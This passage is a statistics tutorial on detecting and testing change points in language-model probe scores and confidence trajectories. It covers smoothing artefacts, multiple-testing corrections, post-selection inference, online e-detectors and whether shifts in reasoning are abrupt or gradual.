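A running mean averages all the scores since the first token. (For a linear probe, averaging the hidden states before scoring gives the same result.) Suppose the scores stay at −1 for 100 tokens and then move to +1. The running mean reaches 0 only at token 200 and +0.5 only at token 400. If the response ends at token 200, a search for one shift in the mean of this averaged signal places the break about 25 tokens late, even without noise. The signal's average over the second 100 tokens is only 0.6 higher than over the first 100, compared with a difference of 2 in the raw scores. The delay grows with the amount of text before the change. Chrabąszcz and colleagues describe the averaged signal as increasingly unresponsive.

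Neighbouring values of a running mean are strongly correlated even if the original scores are independent, with a correlation of 0.995 at token 100. Early values average only a few scores, so they vary much more than later ones, and a test can produce a false break near the start of the response as the mean settles.

Averaging over a fixed window of w tokens limits the delay, because the shift becomes a ramp w tokens long. It also divides the variance of independent scores by w, but the long-run variance stays the same, so a penalty scaled to the smoothed variance is too low by a factor of w. For w = 20, neighbouring smoothed scores have a correlation of 0.95, and the AR(1) formula gives a factor of 39 instead of the correct 20. The formula can therefore overcorrect smoothed scores, but it undercorrects scores whose correlations fade slowly.

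A cumulative maximum keeps the highest value so far, so one spike becomes a permanent step. In a series of 1,000 scores with mean −1, noise variance 1 and a single spike to +3 at token 500, isolating the spike would lower the cost by about 16. This is less than the penalty of 27.6 for two breaks, so the method correctly reports no lasting change. If we take the cumulative maximum first and ignore the rest of the noise, one break at the spike lowers the cost by about 4,000. The maximum also rises in smaller steps without any spike. With independent normal noise, it averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean after 10 tokens, 2.5 after 100 and 3.2 after 1,000.

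Chrabąszcz and colleagues' probe takes the maximum in each dimension before scoring. The score can fall as well as rise, because a high value in some dimensions counts against the property. But a spike in any dimension stays in that dimension's maximum for the rest of the response, even if later values return to normal.

A change-point analysis should therefore start from unpooled scores when they carry enough signal. When only a pooled probe works, the analyst can pool clean responses in the same way and calibrate the threshold on them. This controls false alarms but doesn't recover the true location of a shift.

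### Remedies and their costs

Averaging the scores within each sentence removes much of the token-to-token variation without the overlap that smoothing introduces. With AR(1) noise at ρ = 0.5, the averages of neighbouring 20-token sentences have a correlation of only 0.04. At ρ = 0.94 the correlation is still 0.48, so strongly correlated scores need a further correction. Averaging also makes the break's location less precise, because a detected break can only fall between sentences. A real shift that lasts 11 tokens within a 20-token sentence shrinks to about half its size in the average. Sentences of different lengths also need weights, as in the weighted CUSUM.

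Robust losses limit the effect of spikes by capping how much each score can add to the total loss. Suppose the cap is 9, the squared distance of a score three standard deviations from its segment's mean. Isolating a single spike, however high, then reduces the loss by at most 9, which is too little to offset two break penalties of 13.8 each. However, a real segment in the middle of the response now needs at least four tokens to offset the same penalties, so the cap implicitly sets a minimum segment length. Suppressing fluctuations may also discard useful information. In Chrabąszcz and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, features that measured the volatility of the pooled trajectory were among the best predictors of a wrong answer.

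A block bootstrap joins blocks of clean scores into new series and uses them to set the threshold, as in the calibration of Bagel. It doesn't need to assume that the noise is AR(1). The new series keep the correlation between scores except where blocks join, so the blocks should be much longer than the distance over which the correlation fades. That distance is about 22 tokens for Itkin's detector, so blocks of 20 tokens would be too short. With blocks of 200, a 1,000-token response would provide only five, which is too few to represent the noise.

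If the blocks come from the response under test, the analyst must first subtract the fitted segment means, or the shift ends up in the resampled noise. *A note on studentized confidence intervals for the change-point* (Hušková and Kirch, 2010) uses blocks to build a confidence interval for the change-point's location. In simulations, also dividing by an estimate of the long-run standard deviation improved the intervals. An estimator with flat-top weights, which count correlations at short distances in full, performed much better than the Bartlett estimator, which reduces the weight steadily with distance.

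Standardization puts different responses on a common scale. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, apply it to next-token entropy, but the same statistics work for probe scores. From a fixed reference stretch, they compute the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median. Each later value x then becomes

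z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation for normally distributed noise. The denominator also has a small minimum, because z would otherwise become very large when the values in the reference stretch are nearly identical.

The first six scores of the invented series have a median of −1.05 and a scaled MAD of 1.04, close to the assumed mean of −1 and standard deviation of 1. If the score at token 2 were +10 instead of 0.2, the median and scaled MAD would not change, but the sample mean would rise to 0.6 and the sample standard deviation to more than 4.

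The reference stretch has to represent the rest of the response. Opening tokens would be a poor choice if their scores vary as much as Wu and colleagues found for text detectors. A short stretch also gives an imprecise median, with a standard error of about 0.28 standard deviations for 20 independent scores. CUSUM adds the median's error to every increment, so an error of 0.28 in the wrong direction would add 28 to the sum over 100 tokens if the reference value is 0. Autocorrelation makes the error larger, and the MAD does not correct for this because it measures the spread of individual scores, not their long-run variance.

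## How many breaks would appear by chance when many series are searched?

Noise alone can produce a break, and an analyst who looks in more places will find more of them. A change-point method tries every position in a series, and researchers usually run it on several layers and probes and on many generated responses. They may also try several windows, penalties or kinds of pooling before settling on one. A threshold that accounts for only one of these levels of search will be too low.

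### Positions in one series

The search over positions is easiest to correct for with an unweighted version of the offline CUSUM. Let A_t be the sum of the first t scores, A_n the sum of all n, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The statistic for a split after token t is

U_t = |A_t − (t/n)A_n| / (σ√n)

In the invented series, the first six scores sum to −6, all twelve sum to 0, and σ is 1. U_6 is therefore 6/√12, or 1.73, the largest of the eleven values.

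An analyst who picked the middle split in advance would use a 5% threshold of 0.98. But in long series with no change, the largest U_t exceeds 0.98 about 29% of the time, so the maximum needs its own null distribution. For independent noise, *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the maximum's limiting distribution as that of the largest distance from zero of a Brownian bridge, a random curve that starts and ends at zero. That distance exceeds 1.22 with probability 10%, 1.36 with probability 5% and 1.63 with probability 1%, according to the critical values in *Consistent and powerful CUSUM change-point test for panel data* (2026).

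By this standard, 1.73 is significant at the 1% level. If the noise has an autocorrelation of 0.5, the factor-3 variance correction divides the statistic by √3, which reduces it to 1.00. The Brownian bridge exceeds that value with probability 27%.

Twelve scores are too few for either figure to be reliable. With only eleven possible splits, the largest value tends to be lower than the peak of a continuous curve, so the 5% threshold for independent normal noise is closer to 1.2 than to 1.36. The factor of 3 is also too large for such short segments. The exact factor, which is about 2.0, gives a statistic of 1.22.

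The 1.36 threshold does not apply to the CUSUM statistic with the square-root factor, whose value was about 3.5 for the same split. That factor gives more weight to splits near the ends, so the maximum grows slowly with the length of the series. *Adaptive Quantile Computation for Brownian Bridge in Change-Point Analysis* (2021) covers weights between the two versions, each with its own critical values.

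### Layers, probes and generations

Suppose researchers run five probes on each of 32 layers for 200 generations, which gives 32,000 series. If nothing changes in any series and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, they should expect 1,600 false breaks.

That average is the same whether or not the series are independent, but correlation makes the false breaks cluster. Each layer adds to the vector from the layer before, so an accidental shift in one layer's scores can easily appear in the next layer's at the same token. If all 160 series from a generation moved together, the 1,600 false breaks would come from about ten generations, with 160 matching breaks in each. Finding a break at the same token in 30 layers is therefore much weaker confirmation than finding one in 30 independent series.

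The actual false-alarm rate may also be higher than 5%. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) ran the entire pipeline on random noise and found that tests of probe accuracy with a nominal rate of 5% gave false positives 6.7% to 10% of the time. At a rate of 10%, the example above would produce 3,200 false breaks.

#### Bonferroni correction

The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false break in the whole set, by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. For 32,000 tests, each p-value has to be below about 0.0000016, which raises the threshold for U from 1.36 to 2.65. A shift in the middle of a response would have to be about twice as large to pass. Estimating such small p-values by resampling would take at least 640,000 resamples per series.

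#### False discovery rate

The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported breaks that are false. To control it, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05k/m, where m is the number of tests, and reports the k breaks with the smallest p-values. If 2,000 of the 32,000 series had an obvious change, the procedure would report those 2,000 and about 100 false breaks. Without correction, there would be about 1,500 false breaks.

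The 5% target applies to the list as a whole, so the share of false breaks in one part of the list can exceed it. If the 2,000 real changes all mark the point where the model stops reasoning and starts writing its answer, any break reported in the middle of the reasoning is false, even though the full list meets its target. An analyst interested in the reasoning should test the reasoning tokens as a separate family.

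The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli variant covers any dependence, but with 32,000 tests its thresholds are about 11 times stricter.

#### The maximum statistic

A family-wise error occurs only if the largest statistic in the family exceeds the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains for brain imaging, where researchers test thousands of locations at once. The analyst therefore needs only the null distribution of that maximum, which resampling can provide:

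1. Rearrange the scores of a response to create a version with no change, using the same rearrangement for all 160 series so that their correlations survive.
2. Compute the statistic at every position in every series and record the largest value.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the threshold.

The analyst should first divide each series by its own long-run standard deviation, or the noisiest layers will dominate the maximum. The analyst also takes the maximum across generations to cover all 200.

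The maximum-statistic threshold falls when the series are correlated, but the Bonferroni threshold does not. For the 160 series of one generation, the Bonferroni threshold for U is 2.09. If each probe gave identical scores in all 32 layers, only five series would be distinct, and the maximum-statistic threshold would fall to about 1.6.

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) applied the maximum statistic to the open model Mistral-7B. Robbani searched for places where the model's internal arrangement of demographic groups matched the groups' survey answers, so the statistic was a correlation, not a change in a series. On randomly relabelled data, the 95th percentile of the best correlation among 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention layers) was 0.34 to 0.46. An analyst who tested the best head as if it were the only one would have found many such correlations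 significant.

### Why shuffling tokens gives the wrong null

The first step above requires a valid way to rearrange the scores. Shuffling individual tokens is valid only if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable when nothing has changed. Autocorrelated scores are not exchangeable, and shuffling them breaks up their runs of high and low values. Averages therefore vary less in the shuffled series than in the real one, so the threshold is too low.

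Shuffling a long series gives about the same 5% threshold as independent noise, which is 1.36 for the unweighted CUSUM. A series with an autocorrelation of 0.5 and no change exceeds that threshold about 57% of the time.

Shuffling blocks of consecutive scores preserves the correlation inside each block. *DOMIC* (2026) points out that the test is exact only if the blocks are exchangeable, which short-range correlation does not guarantee. Longer blocks may be closer to exchangeable, but there are fewer ways to order them. The five 200-token blocks of a 1,000-token response can be arranged in only 120 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008, which is too large to pass a Bonferroni correction for even ten series.

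The analyst can estimate the null distribution directly from responses known to contain no change by running the full search on each one and recording the maximum statistic over positions, layers and probes. With 200 such responses, though, the estimate of the 95th percentile is imprecise because it depends on the ten highest values. Simulating from a fitted noise model provides as many series as needed, but the accuracy of the threshold then depends on how well the model describes the real noise.

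To test some hypotheses, the analyst can instead shuffle labels among responses and leave every series intact. For example, shuffling the labels "right" and "wrong" tests whether breaks are more common in wrong answers. If there are several responses per question, the analyst should shuffle labels only within each question, since harder questions may produce both more errors and more breaks.

### Analysis settings

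Three windows, four penalties and two kinds of pooling give 24 analyses of every series. If the analyses were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, 71% of series without a change would show a break in at least one of them. The true figure is lower because all 24 analyses use the same scores, but picking the clearest result still raises the false-alarm rate.

The simplest solution is to fix the settings in advance, using other data. For analyses that don't do this, *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) describes two valid corrections. The first computes a p-value for each setting, accounting for the search over positions, and then applies a Bonferroni correction across the settings. The second repeats the full search, with every setting, in each resample. If the analyst first used the series to narrow down the settings, each resample must repeat that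 step too.

The analyst can treat the probe as fixed when its training data are independent of the responses under test. It is also safe to choose a layer by its accuracy on separate data, but choosing the layer with the clearest break is part of the search.

### Testing a break on the data that located it

An ordinary test comparing the scores before and after a detected break overstates the evidence for a change, because the same scores were already used to choose the split with a large difference. *TUNE* (2024) calls this double dipping. For the invented series, a z-test gives a p-value of 0.0005, which is too small for this reason. Among 1,000-token series of pure noise, more than half would have a "significant" difference at their best split.

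In *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection*, Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019) correct for this with a conditional p-value. It measures how often such a large difference would occur by chance among series in which the method would have reported the same break.

The conditional p-value is calculated by keeping everything about the series fixed except the difference between the two averages, which is 2.0 in the example, and finding every difference for which the method would still report the same break. If the method always reports the best single split, it would choose the one after token 6 for any rise of at least 1.53 or any drop of at least 0.60. With no real change, the difference follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.58. It has a 15.2% chance of being in one of those two ranges and a 0.053% chance of being at least 2.0 in either direction.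 The conditional p-value is the second probability divided by the first, or 0.0035.

The p-value depends on what the test conditions on, as the table shows for the same break.

| What the test takes into account | p-value |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary z-test) | 0.0005 |
| The split was the best of eleven | 0.0035 |
| It also passed a penalty of 5.0 | 0.031 |
| The score also rose instead of falling | 0.066 |

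The last three are all valid, but each extra condition leaves less evidence for the test. Earlier tests conditioned on the direction of every change and the order in which the method found them, mainly to make the calculation easier. Jewell and colleagues avoid these extra conditions, which makes their test more powerful. On a DNA series with 38 estimated breaks, 25 had p-values below 0.05 when they conditioned only on the location of the break under test, compared with 15 under the stricter conditioning.

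That version compares windows of a fixed length h on either side of the break. It tests for a change within h tokens, which is usually more useful than testing for one at an exact token. The analyst can then apply Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg to the p-values of several breaks. For a single break, the maximum statistic is simpler and already valid. A Bonferroni correction over the eleven splits, for instance, gives 0.006.

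The conditional test assumes independent normal noise. With autocorrelated scores, it would again give p-values that are too small.

#### Splitting the data

Another solution is to locate the break with one part of the data and test it with another. Jewell and colleagues found changes with the odd-numbered observations and tested them with the even-numbered ones. This detected fewer changes than their conditional test because it used only half the data to find them. It would also fail for a strongly autocorrelated probe score, since neighbouring tokens have nearly the same noise.

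Splitting by generation avoids this problem, but it cannot confirm an individual break, because token 312 of one response doesn't correspond to token 312 of another. The analyst has to turn the finding into a rule, such as "the layer-20 score rises within ten tokens of the first self-correction", and test the rule on new responses. All responses to the same question should go on the same side of the split.

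Testing on held-out data also corrects the estimated size of an effect. The best head Robbani found for groups defined by race and religion had a correlation of 0.45. When Robbani chose heads on part of the data and measured them on the rest, the correlation was between 0.21 and 0.32.

### How precise is the location?

A significant break can still have an uncertain location. *Graph-Based Change-Point Detection* (2012) describes how to construct a confidence region by testing each candidate location. If the change occurred at a candidate location, the scores before it and the scores after it should contain no other change. The region therefore includes every candidate for which a test detects no change in either part.

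For the invented series, a 95% region built with Bonferroni-corrected tests contains tokens 4 to 10 and token 12, with token 11 narrowly excluded. Even with a shift of two standard deviations, twelve scores are enough to exclude only a few positions. The region is wider than expected from the Bayesian posterior, partly because Bonferroni is conservative.

*Multiscale Change-Point Inference* (Frick, Munk and Sieling, 2013) provides intervals for all the changes at once when there may be several. Its method, SMUCE, considers step functions, which stay flat between changes. Within each flat part, it tests stretches of every length to see whether the scores are too far from the fitted level. The threshold is stricter for short stretches because there are more of them. SMUCE then reports the smallest number of changes for which some step function passes every test.

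The true step function passes all the tests with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, passing requires no more changes than the true function has, so SMUCE reports too many changes with probability at most α. The step functions that pass with the reported number of changes form a confidence set, and the interval for each change is the range of its positions within this set.

These intervals are reliable only if SMUCE has not missed a change, and a strict α makes misses more likely. In one simulated series of 367 observations, Frick and colleagues report that SMUCE found the correct number of changes, eight, for α between 0.2 and 0.9, a range that excludes the usual 0.05. SMUCE also assumes independent observations. *Heterogeneous Change Point Inference* (2015) extends it to noise whose variance differs between segments, which would suit probe scores that vary more near the start of a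 response.

### Monitoring many series as tokens arrive

Running an offline test after every token adds another search, over stopping points. An ordinary 5% test repeated indefinitely will eventually give a false alarm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) introduced e-detectors, which remain valid whenever the analyst chooses to stop.

An e-detector is a non-negative statistic M that satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

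when nothing has changed, for every rule τ that decides when to stop using only the scores so far. By the gambler's argument used for CUSUM, raising an alarm when M reaches 1/α then gives an ARL0 of at least 1/α. This holds even if f_0 is unknown and the scores are not independent.

One way to build an e-detector is

M_t = L_t × (M_{t−1} + 1), with M_0 = 0

where L_t is a non-negative multiplier that averages at most 1 given all earlier scores. For a probe score p_t on the probability scale, we could use L_t = 1 + 2(p_t − 0.2). A score of 0.9 then multiplies the evidence by 2.4, and a score of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.8. This is valid if the expected score before a change is never above 0.2, whatever came before. Autocorrelation makes this condition hard to meet, because after several high scores the next one is likely to be high too. The analyst would have to raise the 0.2, which slows detection,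 or use a multiplier that accounts for the correlation.

The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so layers and probes are easy to combine. If 160 independent detectors each had an ARL0 of 10,000 tokens, the first false alarm would come after about 63 tokens on average. Averaging the 160 statistics and applying the threshold of 10,000 to the result keeps the ARL0 at 10,000 or more, even if the series are correlated, provided each multiplier averages at most 1 given the earlier scores of all the series. In the worst case, only one series responds to the change, and its statistic must grow 160 times larger than if it were monitored alone to trigger the alarm. This requires an extra 5.1 nats, or two to three more tokens if each token adds 2 nats.

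Shin and colleagues also show how to control the chance of any false alarm in a response, which is stricter than controlling ARL0. Each possible starting point for the change gets an initial weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. For responses of up to 10,000 tokens, every starting point could have a weight of 1/10,000. An alarm threshold of 20 would then keep the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the response below 5%. The small weight raises the evidence needed for an alarm by 9.2 nats, which takes about five more tokens if each token adds 2 nats.

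### What a paper should state

Readers can judge a break only if they know how much searching produced it. A paper should report how many series the authors searched, including any left out of the figures, and every setting they tried. It should also explain how they obtained the null distribution, which correction they applied to which tests, and how precisely they located the break. "FDR correction" is too vague, because Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli can give very different results for correlated series. *Neural Correlates of Huntington's Disease Based on Electroencephalography (EEG)* criticises studies of brain recordings for this omission.

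An adequate description might read: "We searched 160 series (32 layers, five probes) in each of 200 responses, using one window length chosen using separate data. To set the threshold, we ran 1,000 simulations of a noise model fitted to other responses, recorded the maximum over all 32,000 series in each simulation, and took the 95th percentile of those maxima. In response 17, the break is at token 412, with a 95% interval from 371 to 430."

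## Is the change abrupt, or does the analysis make it look abrupt?

A method that searches for shifts in the mean can report a break even when the scores drift slowly, because it can describe a series only as flat segments joined by jumps. A reported break is therefore not evidence that the scores changed suddenly. Claims that a language model commits to its answer at one point need a separate test of whether the change was abrupt.

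### Fitting a step to a ramp

Suppose a score rises in a straight line from the first token to the last, without noise. The best single break falls in the middle, even though the score rises no faster there than anywhere else, and it removes 75% of the squared error. Now suppose the score stays at −1, rises to +1 over 20 tokens, and then stays at +1, with flat stretches of equal length. The best break falls halfway up the rise, ten tokens after the change began.

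Penalized segmentation can split a long, gradual rise into several abrupt steps. If a score climbs steadily by four standard deviations over 1,000 tokens, the usual penalty of 2 ln n gives about five breaks. Evenly spaced breaks with jumps of similar size suggest that the real rise is gradual.

A random walk, in which each level is the previous one plus a small random step, has no single change point. Yet splitting a long random walk at its midpoint removes about half the expected squared error, and the best split removes more.

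### How probabilities and alignment create sharpness

Converting logits to probabilities makes a gradual change look sudden. The table shows a logit that rises steadily from −5 to 5 over 20 tokens.

| Tokens | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | −5 to −2 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| 6 to 14 | −2 to 2 | 0.12 to 0.88 |
| 14 to 20 | 2 to 5 | 0.88 to 0.99 |

About three-quarters of the rise in probability happens in 8 of the 20 tokens, although the logit rises at a constant rate. Converting logits to probabilities can also produce a histogram with two peaks. If a logit rises steadily from −10 to 10, the probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9 for 78% of the tokens.

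Aligning series before averaging them can create a step that none of the individual series contains. For example, a random walk of 100 moves, each with a mean of −0.025 and a standard deviation of 1, falls by 2.5 on average. Averaging many such walks position by position gives a straight line that slopes down. But if we first shift each walk so that its largest single fall is at the same place, the average is flat, drops by about 2.5 in one move, and is flat again. This happens because the largest fall in each walk averages about 2.5, which leaves no downward trend in the other moves.

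Averaging without alignment has the opposite effect, making abrupt changes look gradual. If every trace jumps from 0 to 1 in a single token, but at a random position, the average is a smooth ramp. The shape of an average, aligned or not, is weak evidence of the shape of the individual traces.

### Answer entropy in reasoning traces

Xu and colleagues claim that reasoning has two phases with an abrupt transition between them. They measured answer entropy every 128 tokens. On average, it started high, with accuracy below 20%, and then fell to a low level at which accuracy was above 60%.

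Their main figure averages 100 traces after aligning them at the sharpest fall in entropy and stretching them to a common length. This alignment would produce a sharp drop in the average even if the individual traces were random walks. The rise in accuracy is better evidence of a real change at that point, because they did not use accuracy to align the traces. But accuracy kept improving for about 20 steps after the transition, which suggests the answers settled more gradually than the entropy curve implies.

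Across three models, the transition came 30–34% of the way through the trace on easy problems and 52–56% on hard ones. Randomly placed transitions would average 50%, so the hard-problem figures alone would be little evidence of a real transition. The earlier transitions on easy problems are harder to explain as noise. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the transition came earlier, with correlations between −0.26 and −0.45.

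#### Individual traces

Xu and colleagues plotted six individual traces, which they describe as a high plateau, a sharp fall and a low plateau. They also classified traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, by the sign of the log-likelihood ratio at each step. Only 36% of the traces switched to the low-entropy phase once and stayed there, while 63% switched back at least once and 1% never switched.

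Noise alone can flip the sign of a reading, so these percentages do not show that most traces lack a single change point. The estimated divergence between the two phases is 0.87 nats for this model. If both phases were normally distributed with equal variance, about a quarter of the readings at that divergence would have the wrong sign even after a clean change, and nearly every long trace would count as going back.

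A single low reading often came before the answer had settled, so simpler stopping rules stopped too early. On the 63% of traces whose readings went back up, accuracy was 55.6% with full reasoning, 54.1% with CUSUM, and 41.0% with DEER, a rule that stops as soon as one answer is confident enough.

#### What early exit adds

Across three models and three benchmarks, accuracy averaged 64.3% without early stopping and 63.06% when generation stopped at the CUSUM alarm, a drop of 1.3 percentage points. Accuracy with DEER averaged 59.78%. Xu and colleagues report that stopping at the alarm used 11.1% fewer tokens, although the average token counts in their table give a figure of about 10%.

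These results support accumulating evidence before stopping, but they provide little evidence about whether the change is abrupt. The alarm thresholds, between 35 and 125, correspond to theoretical delays of 40 to 95 steps, or about 5,000 to 12,000 tokens. The thresholds are deliberately high, to give accuracy time to stabilise. A detector with delays this long would work about as well whether entropy fell over 20 steps or in one.

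### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured confidence more finely, by cutting the reasoning after every sentence and forcing an answer. The confidence p_i after sentence i is the probability of the answer's first token. The commitment boundary i* is the sentence with the largest rise:

i* = the i that maximises p_i − p_{i−1}

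Because the commitment boundary is defined as the largest rise in confidence, every trace has one, even if confidence climbs evenly. The definition locates a change that may be abrupt, but doesn't establish that it is.

The tests covered three open models and four sets of mathematics, logic and science problems. The boundary came after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens in traces from gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and after 43–68% in traces from gpt-oss-20b.

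#### Evidence that it is sharp

The main evidence comes from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. Confidence was bimodal, with most values close to either the level without reasoning or the level after full reasoning. Across 3,119 traces, the median ratio of the largest rise to the second largest was 4.6 (95% interval 4.3 to 4.9).

The two peaks are weak evidence of an abrupt change, since a steadily rising logit can produce them. The ratio of the largest rise to the second largest is stronger evidence, because it would typically be only about 1.3 in a trace of 30 sentences with independent, normally distributed changes in confidence.

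A ratio of 4.6 is still compatible with a gradual rise across one sentence and its neighbours. Suppose the logit rises steadily by 3.5 per sentence. If it goes from −1.75 to 1.75 in one sentence, confidence rises from 0.15 to 0.85 in that sentence and by only 0.14 in each neighbour, a ratio of 4.9. At 20 tokens per sentence, the logit would need nearly 60 tokens to climb from −5 to 5. The result therefore suggests that most of the change happens within one or a few sentences, but it cannot show that the change happens at one token.

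Scalena and colleagues also average the traces after aligning them at the boundary, and cite the sharp rise there as confirmation of an abrupt shift. This has the same alignment problem as the entropy curves. In a separate experiment, corrupting numbers before the boundary changed the answer more often than corrupting those after it, but this is evidence about what affects the answer, not about how sharp the shift is.

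#### Which traces they kept

The analysis includes only traces in which the model was wrong without reasoning and in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. This filter removes traces in which confidence hardly moved or was high from the start, so the results show how confidence rises when it rises a lot, but not how often that happens. The filter does not force the rise to be abrupt, because a gain of 0.5 could be spread over 20 sentences.

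They also dropped traces in which two different answers began with the same token, because the confidence measure cannot distinguish such answers. This removed 8–9% of traces on average, but 57% of gemma's traces on AIME 2025.

Many of the remaining traces do not contain a single clean transition. In 41% of gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the model was confident of a different answer at least once before reaching its final one. The paper describes its confidence measure, p_i, in one place as the probability of the most likely token and in another as the probability of the final answer's first token. Under the first definition, the largest rise in these traces could mark the point where the model became confident of an answer it later abandoned.

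#### Locating the boundary with a probe

Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise the final answer stage from hidden states at the ends of recent sentences. The probe raised an alarm after it classified two consecutive sentences as belonging to this stage. The table gives results for held-out MATH-500 questions.

| Model | Alarm too early | Exactly at the boundary | Reported as within two steps | No alarm | Median delay, as a share of the trace |
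|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6% | 27% | 92% | 0% | 9% |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 16% | 15% | 62% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 98% | 0% | 19% |

The detection rates of 62–98% are much higher than the exact-match rates of 4–27%, but they may count every alarm after the boundary, not just those within two steps as the column heading indicates. For each model, the early alarms, detections and misses add up to about 100%, which leaves no room for alarms more than two steps late, even though the median delays are 9–30% of the trace.

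On either reading, the probes were better at detecting that the boundary had passed than at locating the sentence where it occurred. Part of the error may come from the target. If confidence rises over several sentences, a little noise determines which sentence has the largest rise, and a probe cannot be expected to predict that noise.

### Belief shifts and backtracking

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues examined whether their pooled probe's probabilities for the four answers shift when the model appears to change its mind in the text. A second language model marked three kinds of inflection: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations.

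In some traces, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from start to finish. On MMLU-Redux, inflections were about half as common in these high-confidence traces as in the others.

| Model | High-confidence traces | Inflections per step, high confidence | Inflections per step, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 of 522 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 124 of 514 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

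The difference is real, but too small to support the abstract's claim that inflections appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. The comparison is also between whole responses, so harder questions could produce both more backtracking and less confident probe scores without the two occurring at the same point in a response.

To test the timing, Boppana and colleagues defined a belief shift as a step where the leading answer's probability changed by at least 20 percentage points from the previous step, and counted inflections in the next ten steps. For GPT-OSS on MMLU-Redux, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of windows without a shift. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, inflections were less common after a shift. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after shifts on MMLU-Redux, but there was no clear pattern on GPQA-Diamond.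 The results changed substantially with the window length and the threshold, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that the timing is inconsistent.

The probability scale may contribute to this inconsistency. A 20-point shift requires a much smaller change in the logit near 50% than near 0% or 100%, so the same noise in the logit produces many more "belief shifts" when the probe's score is near 50%. Repeating the analysis with a threshold in logits would show how much of the pattern depends on the probability scale.

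Individual traces can still show a clear local change. On a question about Python syntax, DeepSeek-R1's probe reached 90% for one option, then moved to another around where the text noted a difference between Python 2 and Python 3. Neither one example nor averages over many questions can establish how common such changes are.

### Measuring how concentrated the movement is

A single number can describe whether a trace moves in one jump or in many small steps. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, resampled the rest of the reasoning 16 times from every 16th token to estimate the distribution of final answers. For each pair of neighbouring points, they computed the movement J, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities. Unlike entropy, J registers a switch from 90% confidence in one answer to 90% confidence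 in another. Their concentration measure over K movements is

PR = (ΣJ)² / (K ΣJ²)

If all the movements are equal, PR is 1. If a single movement accounts for everything, PR is 1/K.

Across 16 models and four benchmarks, PR varied most between traces from the same model on the same task (standard deviation 0.25), less between models (0.21), and least between tasks (0.07). Describing a model's reasoning as "abrupt" or "gradual" therefore leaves out a lot of variation between its traces.

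The most accurate combinations of model and task had a PR 0.92 standard deviations below the task average, meaning their movement was more concentrated. The combinations with the shortest reasoning had a PR 1.27 standard deviations above the average, but this is partly because shorter traces have a higher minimum PR. Traces in that group averaged 56 tokens, which allows only about four movements and a PR no lower than 0.25. Traces in the high-accuracy group averaged 240 tokens, for which the minimum is about 0.07.

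PR also has the scale and noise problems described earlier. The steady logit ramp from −5 to 5 has a PR of 1 in logits but 0.59 in probabilities. Sampling noise instead raises PR. With 16 samples and two equally likely answers, two estimates of an unchanged distribution differ by about 0.14 on average, which adds movement at every point and makes a real jump look more gradual.

### A fair test

A fair test would compare a step with plausible alternatives on individual series. The series should consist of logits for single tokens, without smoothing, alignment or rescaling to a common length. Three models of the mean μ_t cover the main possibilities:

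- a step, where μ_t is a before token θ and b from θ onwards
- a ramp, where μ_t moves from a to b in equal increments over w tokens, starting at θ
- a random walk, where μ_t = μ_{t−1} + u_t and each u_t is a small random move

A step is a ramp with w = 1, so reporting an estimate of w with an interval is more informative than labelling the change a step or a ramp. The step, ramp and random-walk models all need the same noise model, and it must include autocorrelation, because otherwise the random walk could fit the autocorrelation in the noise.

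The invented series of twelve scores shows how hard the comparison can be. The table gives minus twice each model's log-likelihood, leaving out a constant and assuming independent noise with variance 1. The last column adds ln 12 for each parameter, as in BIC.

| Model | Parameters | Cost | Cost with BIC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 21.3 | 23.7 |
| Straight line over all twelve tokens | 2 | 10.3 | 15.3 |
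| Step after token 6 | 3 | 9.3 | 16.7 |
| Random walk plus noise | 2 | 16.5 | 21.5 |

The step fits slightly better than the line, but the line has one fewer parameter and therefore the better BIC. BIC is only a rough guide when a model includes a break. Still, the scores provide strong evidence that the mean rose and almost none about whether it rose suddenly.

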